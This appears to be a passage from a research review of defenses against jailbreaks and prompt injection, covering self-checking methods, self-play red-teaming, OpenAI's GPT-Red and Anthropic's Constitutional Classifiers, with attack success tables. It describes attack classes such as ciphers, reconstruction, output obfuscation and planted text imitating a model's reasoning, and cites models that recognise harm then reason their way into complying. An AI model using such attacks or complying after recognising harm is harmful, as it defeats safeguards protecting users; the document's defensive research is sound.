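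Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from an undefended model with probability *a*, and the check misses a share *m* of harmful answers. The attack then succeeds with probability *a* × *m*. A new attack class may raise *a* close to 1, because the model never learned to refuse it. If the check misses 5 percent of harmful answers whatever attack produced them, the new class still succeeds only about 5 percent of the time. The case for judging answers depends on *m* staying about the same from one attack class to the next.

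### Recognizing harm and refusing it

A model can often identify a request as harmful even when it would still obey it. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a defense on this observation. One copy of a model answers the request while a second copy checks the same request for harmful content or intent. The user receives the answer only if the second copy finds neither.

Wang and colleagues tested this defense against the main types of jailbreak known at the time. It reduced the average attack success rate by 66 percent on GPT-3.5, to 23.6 percent, and by 88 percent on GPT-4, to 5 percent. The reduction on GPT-3.5 ranged from 9 to 97 percent depending on the attack, so the model detected some disguised requests far better than others. The two copies run at the same time, so over 95 percent of normal prompts had no extra delay in three of four configurations. With the defense,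 GPT-4 answered slightly fewer of 805 ordinary requests. Harmless requests that sound alarming are a bigger problem, as the Manifold Trajectory Kinetics test showed.

Wang and colleagues also trained a cheaper judge, based on Llama 2 7B, on GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts from an Anthropic collection. It beat seven other defenses in 55 of 60 combinations of attack and target model. The training prompts didn't come from the attack methods used in the test, but the designers knew those methods. SelfDefend checks only the request, so a good enough disguise can fool it.

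Studies of models' internals help explain why a model can recognize a harmful prompt and still not refuse it. Researchers look for "directions", patterns of internal activity that grow stronger as a model treats a prompt as harmful or is about to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harm and for refusal separate in some layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. An attack could therefore suppress refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

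In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), one attack cut a small model's refusals of harmful prompts from 100 to 3 percent. The harmful prompts it complied with scored 0.975 on an internal measure of harm, compared with 0.966 for those it refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless prompts. The measure was taken at a point before the attack's text, so this attack could not have changed it. The result shows that a model can recognize harm and still comply, but other attacks might disrupt that recognition.

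Some attacks do weaken a model's recognition of harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the internal reading of harm in most of the models it tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Asking the same model whether the same request is harmful would help less against these attacks. The harm may still be recognizable in the answer, which states openly what the request disguised. *HARC* proposes that recognition of harm may persist while a model writes, even after an attack has got past its initial refusal.

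More reasoning doesn't necessarily close the gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal drops abruptly just before the answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that clearly identify a request as harmful and then reason their way to fulfilling it. A self-check needs some way to make the model's judgment control what it writes.

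### Checking a partial answer

Progressive Self-Reflection, or PSR, puts that control in ordinary software. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, have the software pause the model every 32 tokens. Suppose an attack has led a model to begin explaining how to track a partner's phone in secret. The check then works as follows:

1. The software inserts a sentence that introduces a check for harm, quotes the text so far and breaks off where the verdict should come.
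2. It compares the probabilities the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
3. If "harmless" is at least as likely, it removes the inserted sentence and lets the model continue.
4. If "harmful" is more likely, it deletes everything after the last checkpoint that passed. The model then tries again from there, or the software returns a safe reply.

The model can't override this check with an argument, because the software reads only two probabilities. But the software adds no knowledge of its own, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that PSR can catch only what the underlying model recognizes as harmful.

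They tested PSR against eight published jailbreak methods. The table gives attack success rates with no defense and with checks that continue until the answer ends.

| Attack method | Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | Llama 3.1 8B, with PSR | Qwen2.5 7B, undefended | Qwen2.5 7B, with PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimized strings of text) | 73.9% | 15.8% | 43.5% | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved prompts) | 72.9% | 0% | 27.0% | 1.0% |
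| PAIR (prompts refined by another model) | 28.6% | 18.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten requests in a scenario) | 80.5% | 23.9% | 47.2% | 9.9% |
| CodeChameleon (requests disguised with code) | 96.4% | 60.5% | 93.3% | 30.2% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 86.6% | 29.1% | 88.7% | 0.6% |
| ICA (examples in the prompt) | 49.6% | 0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| MSJ (many examples in the prompt) | 48.6% | 0.3% | 36.2% | 8.4% |

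PSR reduced every rate, often greatly, without retraining the main model. Dividing each rate with PSR by the undefended rate gives a rough estimate of *m*. But on Llama, that estimate ranges from zero for AutoDAN to more than 60 percent for PAIR and CodeChameleon, so the form of the attack affects how well the check works. This is the most important result here for unseen attack classes, because a new class could be more like CodeChameleon than AutoDAN.

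Phan and colleagues write that Llama's rates are below 30 percent for all methods after eight checks, but their table lists 70.7 percent for CodeChameleon at that point. Their headline result, a fall from 77.5 to 5.9 percent on Llama, comes from HExPHI, a collection of harmful prompts. On AdvBench, another such collection, the undefended model gave unsafe answers less than 1 percent of the time, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

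Repeating the check helped little. The base version of Llama, which has no safety training, gave unsafe answers to 96.2 percent of the AdvBench prompts. One check reduced this to 16.8 percent, a second to 16.5 percent, and checking to the end of the answer to 16.2 percent. If the mistakes on the second check had been independent of those on the first, the rate would have fallen to about 3 percent, so the model evidently kept missing the same harmful answers.

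False alarms can accumulate too. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless passage 1 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, an answer with ten checks would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag. A false flag does less harm in PSR because the model can try again. PSR had little effect on scores in mathematics, general knowledge and summarization, but none of those tasks is a good test of how it handles harmless requests that look harmful.

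Frequent checks also take time, so Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks each request needs. With this network, Llama processed a set of ordinary summaries in about 4,000 seconds, and in a separate test 8 percent of attacks succeeded. When Llama used one check for every request, the summaries took 4,822 seconds and 10 percent of attacks succeeded.

On Qwen2.5 14B, PSR was competitive with separate safety models but had different weaknesses. Two detectors that examine only the request stopped every CodeChameleon attack, while PSR let 31.5 percent succeed. But one of those detectors let 64 percent of DeepInception attacks through, compared with 5.3 percent for PSR. An attack's unusual format can make it easy to spot in the request even when the model doesn't recognize the harm in its own answer.

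PSR's main model was not trained on any of the eight attacks, so all were unseen in the weakest sense. But all eight dated from 2023 or 2024, and the designers chose them for the test. Nobody established that the attacks were new to the models, so the test can't show how PSR handles an attack class that appeared after a model's training.

### Training a model to interrupt itself

*REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) aims to make the same kind of interruption routine. It focuses on indirect jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside a task so that the harm emerges only as the model works through it. In the paper's measurements, harmful content from these attacks appeared only after the first 20 tokens, too late for a refusal at the start of the answer.

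In the first stage, the model learns from written examples. To make these examples, Ma and colleagues produced 1,500 attack prompts with one indirect attack method, DRA. They cut off the model's answers at random points and had GPT-5 write a short reflection on what had gone wrong and what to do instead. Each example then continues to a safe ending. They added 500 ordinary requests to preserve the model's general abilities.

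The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. For each request, the model writes eight answers. An answer earns 1 point if a judge finds it harmless and 0 if not. Reflection adds 0.3 if the answer ends up harmless and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't:

| | Harmless final answer | Harmful final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model reflected | 1.3 | −0.3 |
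| Model didn't reflect | 1 | 0 |

The worst score therefore goes to a model that reflects and then complies anyway, which is the pattern in *Self-Jailbreaking*.

Ma and colleagues report the defense rate, the share of attacks that fail. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 10 to 92.3 percent for DRA and from 30–43 percent to 93–98 percent for three other indirect attacks. Results on Qwen2.5 7B were similar. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for PSR, because the two papers report different success rates for GCG attacks on the same undefended Llama model, 74 percent in one and about 22 percent in the other.

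Once training is complete, the defense makes answers only slightly longer and slower. On a set of harmful requests, the average answer grew from 296 to 303 tokens, and the time it took rose from 0.235 to 0.249 seconds. The model's score on grade-school mathematics also improved, from 84.5 to 90.2 percent. Ma and colleagues didn't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in their tests of general usefulness, so we can't tell from those scores whether over-refusal increased.

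Ma and colleagues did withhold whole attack methods from training. In one comparison, they trained four versions of the model, each on a different indirect attack, and tested all four on DRA. The three versions not trained on DRA blocked 90.6 to 92.3 percent of DRA attacks, and the version trained on it blocked 92.3 percent. This is strong evidence that the habit carries over from one indirect attack to another. But Ma and colleagues attribute the result to a weakness that all four methods share. If they are right, the four methods belong to one attack class, so the test didn't withhold a whole class. They also compared training settings on three of the benchmarks in their main results, including DRA and GCG, so those benchmarks weren't fully independent of the tuning.

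A more distant test places harmful examples in the prompt before the real request, which can lead a model to continue the pattern. Ma and colleagues ran it on 100 requests with increasing numbers of examples.

| Harmful examples in the prompt | Defense rate, base model | Defense rate, Reflector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 98% |
| 4 | 9% | 83% |
| 8 | 2% | 78% |
| 16 | 0% | 72% |

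Reflector was not trained on this kind of attack, but it still blocked 72 percent of requests in a setting where the base model blocked none. This is probably the paper's best evidence for protection beyond a single attack class. The protection weakened as the number of examples grew, and the test doesn't show where the decline would stop. The attack method was also public when Ma and colleagues built the defense, so it was unseen only in that they left it out of training.

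It is less clear that reflection itself provides the protection. When Ma and colleagues prevented the model from writing the marker that opens a reflection, its defense rate on DRA fell only from 92.3 to 90.8 percent. They conclude that the model has internalized the correction, but training may instead have mainly taught it to refuse more, with reflection as a visible side effect. Removing the reflection bonus lowered the defense rate on DRA to 83.7 percent. However, three of the five scores they report for the version without the bonus are identical to those of the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison may contain an error.

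### Combining checks on requests and answers

*SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks both the user's request and the model's answer. The model first summarizes what the user wants and refuses if the aim is clearly harmful. Otherwise, it writes an answer and scores the risk in it from 0 to 1. It sends the answer to the user if the score is below 0.3, refuses if it is above 0.7, and rewrites the answer if it is in between. An accepted answer therefore takes at least three rounds of generation instead of one.

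On Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, five attack methods succeeded 0 to 8 percent of the time against SafeBehavior. A plain check of the finished answer did nearly as well on Qwen, but on Mistral three of the five methods still succeeded 20 to 28 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tested SafeBehavior's stages separately. Attacks succeeded 3 percent of the time on average when it only scored the answer and 6 percent when it only examined the request. Combining the two brought the average close to zero. The defense needed no training on attacks, but all five methods were already public.

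Zhao and colleagues found no false alarms on borderline harmless requests. They had generated 150 of these, and even if they used them all, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2 percent.

Lin, You and colleagues (2026) show in *Reflect-Guard* how reflection can increase false alarms. They trained a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, to write a short analysis of each request before its verdict, using 1,000 examples annotated by GPT-4o-mini. The share of disguised harmful prompts that it caught rose from 51 to 92 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 142 of 945 harmless prompts. Before the training, it had wrongly flagged 34 by the paper's count, or about 44 based on the paper's precision figure. Many of the new errors involved role play or sensitive topics, which the classifier had learned to associate with attacks. The analysis adds roughly 50 to 100 tokens per request.

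Most of the gain in detection seems to have come from the extra training rather than from reflection. The classifier missed at least 150 fewer harmful prompts than before, but a version trained without reflection missed only 29 of the prompts that the reflective version caught. Half of the training examples came from the same collection as the main test, so that test didn't withhold an attack class. The remaining misses were mostly privacy violations and social stereotypes, which were rare in the training examples. So even a familiar attack can involve a kind of harm that a classifier hasn't seen in training.

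### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

A judge is most useful when it succeeds where the model writing the answer has failed. If the two share training data, they may fail together. Let *g* be the probability that the generator fails on an attack, *j* the probability that the judge fails on it, and *ρ* the correlation between their failures. The probability that both fail is

*gj* + *ρ* √(*g*(1 − *g*) *j*(1 − *j*))

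If two models each fail on 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.21, both fail on 2.9 percent. If each fails on only 1 percent of attacks, the same correlation makes a joint failure about 22 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent, so shared mistakes matter more as models improve.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, even when they came from different companies. The judges were comparing the work of AI systems, not screening jailbreaks, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

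*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading another model tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. It especially overrates models from its own company or family. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialized decision model's confident errors.

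Models also tend to be too lenient when they judge their own answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors in a model's own output and in outside text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 percent of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found similar leniency about safety. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection when the change appeared to be its own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just produced.

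These results make it surprising that PSR works as well as it does. One reason may be that its inserted sentence refers to "the generated text", which could make the text look less like the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* also found that models correct themselves more often after a word such as "But" or "However" is inserted, and PSR's interruption may have a similar effect. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends moving the review to a new session, so that the model reads its own work as if it came from someone else. For a jailbreak, a judge that saw only the answer in a new session would also not be exposed to the attacker's text, but it would lack the context to interpret an ambiguous answer.

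Most research on self-correction concerns factual and reasoning errors. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concludes that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available. A model can run code to see whether it fails, but it usually has no such test for harm. However, work on recognition and refusal shows that a jailbroken model often has the relevant knowledge, so judging harm may be easier for it than finding a mistake in a proof.

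### Harm that no single answer contains

Even a perfect judge of individual answers would miss harm that exists only in a combination of them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful aim into requests that together accomplish it, although no single request does. A judge that sees only one request and its answer finds nothing wrong, because that exchange is harmless on its own.

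*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) built a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents on this principle. A language model split each task into an average of six steps, intended to keep any single step from containing both the ability and the details that made the whole task harmful. Three separate safety models then checked whether each step looked harmless on its own.

Some multi-turn attacks are easier to catch because the conversation eventually produces an openly harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues tested one such attack, Siege. Against a plain check of each answer, it succeeded 74 percent of the time in the first round and 96 percent by the third, while SafeBehavior held it to 14 percent. Reflector raised its base model's defense rate against another multi-turn attack from 21 to 91 percent. These results don't cover a user who asks harmless-looking questions in separate sessions and assembles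 the answers elsewhere.

When an agent carries out the steps itself, a judge can look at the whole sequence. The misuse monitoring benchmark defines a harm window from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it executes the overall goal. A monitor has to recognize the pattern within that window, because a correct verdict after the agent has acted comes too late. Prompt injection raises the same difficulty in a single step, since a monitor can't tell from an action alone who asked for it.

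### What the proofs about filters rule out

Two theoretical papers identify limits on what any filter can guarantee. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with filters for programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, such as being malicious, so a perfect filter for programs is impossible. But the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a filter would block many harmless programs.

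Their second result concerns filters that see only a model's output. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible rewriting a user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden after rewriting because the user can recover it. For any text the filter permits, some reversible rewriting turns a forbidden text into that text, so the filter can't rule out that it is a rewritten forbidden text. By the third assumption, the filter must block it. The same argument applies to every other text, so the filter must permit everything or nothing.

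This proof relies on the mere possibility that a harmless-looking answer encodes a dangerous one. For an ordinary weather report to stand for a particular set of dangerous instructions, the user would need a code that already contained those instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would usually need a method that doesn't depend on knowing the output in advance, such as encryption. Ordinary encryption produces scrambled-looking text, which a filter could block. The proof also doesn't cover a filter that reads the request and the answer together, although Glukhov and colleagues expect their other arguments to apply to such a filter.

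One of those arguments is that a user can assemble forbidden content from permitted answers. But the user must know how the parts fit together, and sometimes that is the hard part. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that supplies single letters teaches nothing to someone who already knows which letters to request.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that some harmful prompts can be indistinguishable from harmless ones. Their main proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. One version requires squaring a number *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Someone who knows the prime factors of *n* can take a shortcut. If *n* is 77, for example, knowing that 77 = 7 × 11 lets them get the result of squaring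 2 a hundred times with only four squarings. For a large *n*, finding the factors is impractical, so everyone else has to do all *t* squarings.

Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves a time-lock puzzle in its input and follows an instruction hidden behind it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that innocent prompts are varied enough to disguise this one. It shows that some models can't have an efficient prompt filter, but not that any existing chatbot is one of them. Ball and colleagues describe their model's behavior as contrived.

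Their result about outputs is more relevant to self-checks. For any model, they construct another whose outputs are harmful by some measure but indistinguishable from the first model's outputs, even to a filter with more computing time than the model. The measure of harm is part of the construction, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The theorem therefore applies to cases such as a complicated business plan with a concealed harmful effect, and has little relevance to a plainly written guide to fraud.

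Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't ensure safety and that judgment has to be part of the model's intelligence. This lends some support to self-reflective defenses, since a model judging itself doesn't have to be weaker than the model it judges. But neither paper proves that self-reflection works, and the proofs assume an untrusted model, which can't be relied on to judge itself honestly.

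The proofs rule out certain guarantees, but they don't set a minimum attack success rate for an ordinary model, so an imperfect defense could still be useful. Glukhov and colleagues don't consider methods that read a model's internal activity. They recommend access controls, which limit what a model can do with material from untrusted sources. For example, an email assistant that can't send anything on the instructions of a web page won't obey an injected instruction to forward a message, even if it fails to recognize the attack.

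## Training on attacks that models invent

During training, a developer can have a model write thousands of attacks, run each one against the model that needs protection, and train that model on the ones that succeed. A model that generates attacks while a user waits has time for only a few and can't test any of them. Training also shortens the user's wait, because the trained model doesn't have to list threats before it answers.

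More attempts make a model more likely to produce rare kinds of attack. If each independent attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an attack from a particular class, 26,000 attempts, the number of starting requests in one recent experiment, would have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one. But more attempts won't help if the model never produces attacks of that class.

A trained defense stops learning when the developer releases it, so it has to work against attacks that someone may write months later. Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation (ASE) has the advantage of letting a model read the attack before it lists threats.

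### One model on both sides

In self-play, a model improves by competing against itself or against other models that are also learning. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present a version called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. A round works as follows:

1. The attacker receives a plainly worded request, which may be harmful or harmless.
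2. It reasons in private and rewrites the request, either to disguise a harmful aim or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten request. It also reasons in private, then answers.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward in each role.

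Let *h* be the reward for a harmless answer and *r* the reward for refusing only when appropriate. The defender then scores as follows:

| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *r* |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | *h* − *r* |
| Harmful | Harmful | −*h* − *r* |
| Harmless | Helpful and harmless | *h* + *r* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *r* |

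The attacker gets the same amount with the opposite sign. It also earns a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Both roles earn a reward for following the required format. Half of the starting requests are harmless, because a defender trained only on attacks could win by refusing everything. Oddly, a careful partial answer to a harmful request scores no better than refusing a harmless one, so the model has little reason to learn the kind of reply that ASE encourages.

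Liu and colleagues also prove a result that in theory covers unseen attack classes. If play reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, at least by the judge's scoring. The proof gives a plain refusal a score of zero. Since the defender could always refuse, its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist.

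In practice, the attacker is a model that can produce only a limited range of attacks. If it never tries a certain class of attack, self-play can converge while the defender still fails on that class. The rewards in the table also differ from those in the proof, where a refusal always scores zero. The theorem is a reason to try self-play, but we can't use it to determine how safe the trained model is.

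### What self-play achieved

The results on existing tests are good. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 67.5 to 21.4 percent for disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection, and from 54 to 23.9 percent for jailbreaks from the *Do Anything Now* collection. The model answered slightly more of the harmless requests that sound harmful than before, but fewer of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, 93.6 percent instead of 98.4. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95 percent, is less impressive than it sounds because it matches a test of plainly worded harmful requests, where Llama's rate was already low and fell from 6.3 to 0.3 percent.

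These tests used new attack prompts but didn't withhold any attack class from training. The attacker could invent any disguise, so the training attacks may have included the classes that appeared in the tests.

Attacks spread over several messages come closer to a withheld class, because each training round is a single exchange. One such attack, X-Teaming, succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B 76 percent of the time before self-play and 66 percent afterward. Its success rate fell from 88 to 80 percent on the 7B version and from 88 to 62 percent on the 3B version. Training on single messages evidently helped somewhat, but X-Teaming still worked most of the time. By comparison, self-play halved the success rate of PAIR, which refines a single prompt, from 21.8 to 10.8 percent on the 14B model.

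It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the attacker learning. Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5 14B on a fixed set of attacks. When both versions also trained on ordinary conversations, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2 percent of the time after self-play and 50.5 percent after training on fixed attacks. On the *Do Anything Now* jailbreaks, the rates were nearly the same, at 10.6 and 10.4 percent. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play did better on both tests, but the model became noticeably worse at following everyday instructions.

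### Why play settles on a few attacks

Self-play rewards an attacker for succeeding, whether or not the attack is new. Once the attacker finds a trick that works, training makes that trick more common, and the attacker tries fewer alternatives that might have worked better. If the defender never changes, the trick keeps working and the attacks keep narrowing. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 percent of its attacks ended up using a single tactic from a list of 35. Against a defender that was also learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of attacks. The variety was equivalent to 4.6 equally common tactics, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender.

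This is a clear improvement, but 4.6 is still small, and a list of 35 known tactics can't capture one that nobody has described. Liu and colleagues call some of the attacks genuinely novel, partly because the original model assigned their wording a much lower probability. As with perplexity filters, unlikely wording is weak evidence that an attack works for a new reason. Training the defender on successful attacks doesn't guarantee variety either, since Tava's experiment did this too and the attacks still became more alike.

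OpenAI encountered the same problem at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model trained mainly to find prompt injections. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders, including ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

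GPT-Red can also test an attack on the defender and revise it based on the response before submitting a final version. It receives a goal, such as making an agent leak simulated private data, and may change one thing the agent reads, such as a search result. Automated checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. The defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so it earns nothing by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

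The search found at least one kind of attack that was new to the researchers, in which planted text imitates the defender's reasoning. Another research group found it independently at about the same time. I consider this the strongest evidence so far that models can find an attack class before their designers know of it. But the model found it by testing its attempts on a target, as Google's Big Sleep did with its own discovery.

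### New attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on several kinds of withheld material. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, which measures resistance to new instances. It also withheld one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of software work by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89 percent in the best one.

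Withholding software work from training is a demanding test of whether a defense carries over to new settings. It doesn't withhold an attack class, though, because an attack can work for the same reason in a code file as in an email. The attacks on software agents also came from GPT-Red, which had generated the training attacks. In another test, GPT-Red attacked the finished model in unfamiliar scenarios and succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. In either test, an attacker that hadn't generated the training attacks might do better.

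Attacks written by people provide a more independent test. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a dataset from a 2025 prompt injection competition, after a human check overturned one apparent success. This is an excellent result, but the test was static because people wrote the attacks against earlier models. Nobody selected the attacks because their classes were missing from training, either. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9 percent of attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. Because GPT-Red had already found that class and supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks, the figure probably measures resistance to new instances of a familiar class.

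Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red hasn't. They also trained it less on ordinary jailbreaks, attacks in images and attacks over several messages. OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, but CybersecAsia reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Training against prompt injection may do little to stop jailbreaks, which exploit different weaknesses.

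### Training a classifier from a rulebook

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models, trained on invented examples, that guard the main one. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a rulebook that lists harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the rulebook might list obtaining restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

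A model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Another model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents further attacks. The developers train one classifier to check requests and another to check each answer as the main model writes it.

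The invented attacks therefore start from techniques the designers already know. To handle an unseen class of attack, the classifiers have to recognize harmful subject matter in an unfamiliar disguise. It is easy to add a new kind of harm to the rulebook, but the rulebook doesn't list the disguises people will invent.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get their prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. About 183 people actively participated over two months, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

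Participants could use any attack they liked, so this was a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A guard that refuses so many requests of every kind will stop many new attacks too, but it would be impractical to offer to the public.

A second version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7 percent. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14 percent. The researchers also built a set of 5,681 attempts from techniques and text changes left out of the classifiers' training examples. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, so the set probably included some attack classes that were absent from training.

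The 95 percent figure still doesn't cleanly measure protection against unseen classes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the paper, reports that the test used 10,000 prompts, far more than the withheld set contained. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to set the level of suspicion at which the system blocked an exchange, and the designers knew all the attacks before running the test.

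The classifier that read answers did better on the withheld attacks than on familiar ones, which supports the idea of judging answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that many of the withheld attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. They also note that the unfamiliar techniques changed the requests, so the answers weren't necessarily unfamiliar to that classifier.

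### The public test and later breaches

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by these classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The most successful strategies used ciphers, role play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection. These were all known kinds of attack, so the defense had gaps even against methods that were familiar in general terms. Participants could also use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company could update a deployed system once it noticed an attack.

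*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing found two broad classes of attack that got past the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has seen the request can understand it.

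Anticipating a class of attack doesn't guarantee that a defense will block it. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated something close to output obfuscation and trained the classifier that read requests to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, but some attempts still got through. These attacks do make the model less useful to the user. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent.

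Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. In the final system, a small detector first checks the main model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to this classifier. Paid attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the system and made 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness. A weakness counted as serious if the attack worked on more than five of eight questions.

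The older system had shown 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts should have revealed between three and four. If each discovery were independent, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none, so the new system is probably more robust, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The payments and questions also changed between some of the tests.

The final system refused 0.05 percent of requests during a month of real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent and says the system adds about 1 percent to computation. The drop overstates the new design's improvement, because the older type of system refused only 0.073 percent in the new paper's comparison. Still, at 0.05 percent, the protection no longer depends on refusing a large share of everyday requests.

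A universal jailbreak may exist even if a paid contest fails to find one. Contestants found none for an intermediate version of the new system, but experts working outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after researchers found a jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially "narrow, non-universal". The company later restored Fable 5 with an updated classifier, so the original training hadn't been enough.

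### Teaching a model to apply the rules

Safety training can also teach a model the rules and how to reason from them. OpenAI introduced this method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. A model first receives a request with the relevant safety rules and writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, selects the good examples. The developers then remove the rules from the examples and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules.

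A model could better resist unseen attacks if it works out what a disguised request means before deciding whether to comply. OpenAI tested this by training one version of a model only on unencoded English requests. That version resisted jailbreaks in other languages and in encoded text about as well as one trained on a wider range of examples.

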